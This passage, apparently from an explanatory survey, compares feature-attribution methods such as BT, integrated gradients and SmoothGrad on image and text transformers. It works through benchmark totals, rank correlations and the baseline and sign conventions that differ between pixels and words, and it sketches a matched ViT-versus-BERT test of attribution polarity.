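
To compare methods, Li and colleagues standardised each measure within a model and added the results, so the totals show only how a method did relative to the others on the same model. These are the totals for the methods they ran on every transformer. BT, which traces token contributions through a transformer, has two versions. Three of the people who developed the benchmark also developed BT.

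| Model | BT, two versions | Generic attention attribution | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Images* | | | | |
| ViT-Small | 3.0, 2.8 | −0.7 | −2.7 | −2.3 |
| ViT-Base | 2.6, 1.9 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| ViT-Large | 1.7, 2.0 | −4.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| MAE-ViT-Base | 4.9, 4.8 | −5.7 | −3.1 | −1.0 |
| *Text* | | | | |
| DistilBERT | 1.9, 2.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −5.1 |
| BERT-Base | 1.2, 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −5.6 |
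| BERT-Large | −0.9, −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −4.1 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | 1.3, 0.8 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −3.7 |
| RoBERTa | −0.1, 0.5 | −0.4 | 2.9 | −2.5 |

SmoothGrad ranks last on all five text models but on none of the image models. Integrated gradients ranks last on ViT-Base and first on BERT-Base. BT ranks first on every vision transformer but on only two of the text models.

Rank correlations calculated from these totals give a rough idea of how much the kind of input matters. They average 0.73 for pairs of vision transformers, 0.48 for pairs of text models and 0.17 for pairs with one of each. Each correlation means little on its own, because it covers only five methods, two of them nearly identical, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. A method's good results on photographs therefore give little reason to expect good results on reviews.

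Some of the gap probably comes from the benchmark. The painted patches exist only for images, and Li and colleagues' breakdown of the text results by measure shows just three measures. PScore compares heatmaps between models, so typical behaviour scores higher and a faithful explanation of an unusual model can score poorly. The text totals also include LIME, so they were standardised over six methods.

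Results can differ just as much between studies of the same kind of input. Generic attention attribution has the lowest total of the five on ViT-Large and MAE-ViT-Base, but the highest SaCo coefficient on ViT-Base, ViT-Large and a third vision transformer together. Changing the measure can therefore reverse a method's ranking even when the inputs are still images.

### Differences in the data and differences in convention

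Some differences between image and text classifiers come from their inputs. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so only fairly large regions have measurable effects, and there is no definitive way to draw their borders. Text is already divided into words. Words can also be redundant, as "awful" and "disgusting" were in the earlier review, but a single "not" can change the prediction, which a single pixel hardly ever does.

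The values used to replace removed features also differ between images and text. Black is meaningful in a photograph, so a black baseline makes a missing pixel look the same as a dark one. The all-zero vector often used as a baseline for text doesn't correspond to any ordinary word, so no word scores zero just because it matches the baseline. Most image classifiers also have no counterpart to BERT's mask token.

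A third difference is how noise affects the input, which probably explains why SmoothGrad fails on text. Adding noise to a word vector produces a vector that matches no word, while a slightly noisy photograph is still a photograph. Li and colleagues suggest that the right amount of noise is hard to find for text.

Other differences are conventions that the inputs don't require. The hundreds of components of a word vector get separate scores, as do the three colours of a pixel. People who apply input times gradient to text usually add these scores with their signs, while people who work with images often take absolute values first. Without multiplication by the vector, the raw gradient of a word vector would have the same trouble with signs as the raw gradient of a pixel.

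Saifullah and colleagues show that the same convention can be used for text and images. The models in their study read a scanned page as both text and image. They add the signed scores within each word and within each patch of 16 by 16 pixels. A patch with three colour channels has 768 values, as many as the vector of a one-token word in their models, so the two totals are comparable.

For words split into several tokens, they divide the total score by the number of tokens. This keeps long words from looking important merely because they have more tokens, but the score no longer reflects the effect of removing the word. A word of three tokens with scores of 0.1 each gets 0.1, although removing it would lower the output by 0.3 if the effects added up. Dividing preserves the sign of the score but may reduce importance correlation.

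Saifullah and colleagues also choose replacement values by experiment, extending Hase and colleagues' approach for text. They list several candidate values for each kind of input, use every combination to replace a random 10%, 25%, 40% and 80% of the words and patches, and measure how well the model still performs. Across 8 datasets and 4 models, occlusion, which scores each part by removing it and measuring the change, ranked as the most faithful method overall, though it had the usual advantage of resembling the tests.

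Neither *M4* nor Liu and colleagues measured polarity consistency on matched text and image classifiers. *M4* includes similar transformers for images and text but doesn't test the sign of the attributions separately. Liu and colleagues tested the sign, but with different models and tasks for text and images.

A matched test would be easy to set up. ViT-Base and BERT-Base are transformers of similar size, and an image split into 196 patches has about as many parts as the average IMDB review has tokens. An evaluator could train each model on a two-class task, explain the same output with the same method, sum the signed scores within each patch or word, and remove the highest-scoring patch or word by blocking attention to it. If violation rates still differed, the conventions of image software could not be the cause.
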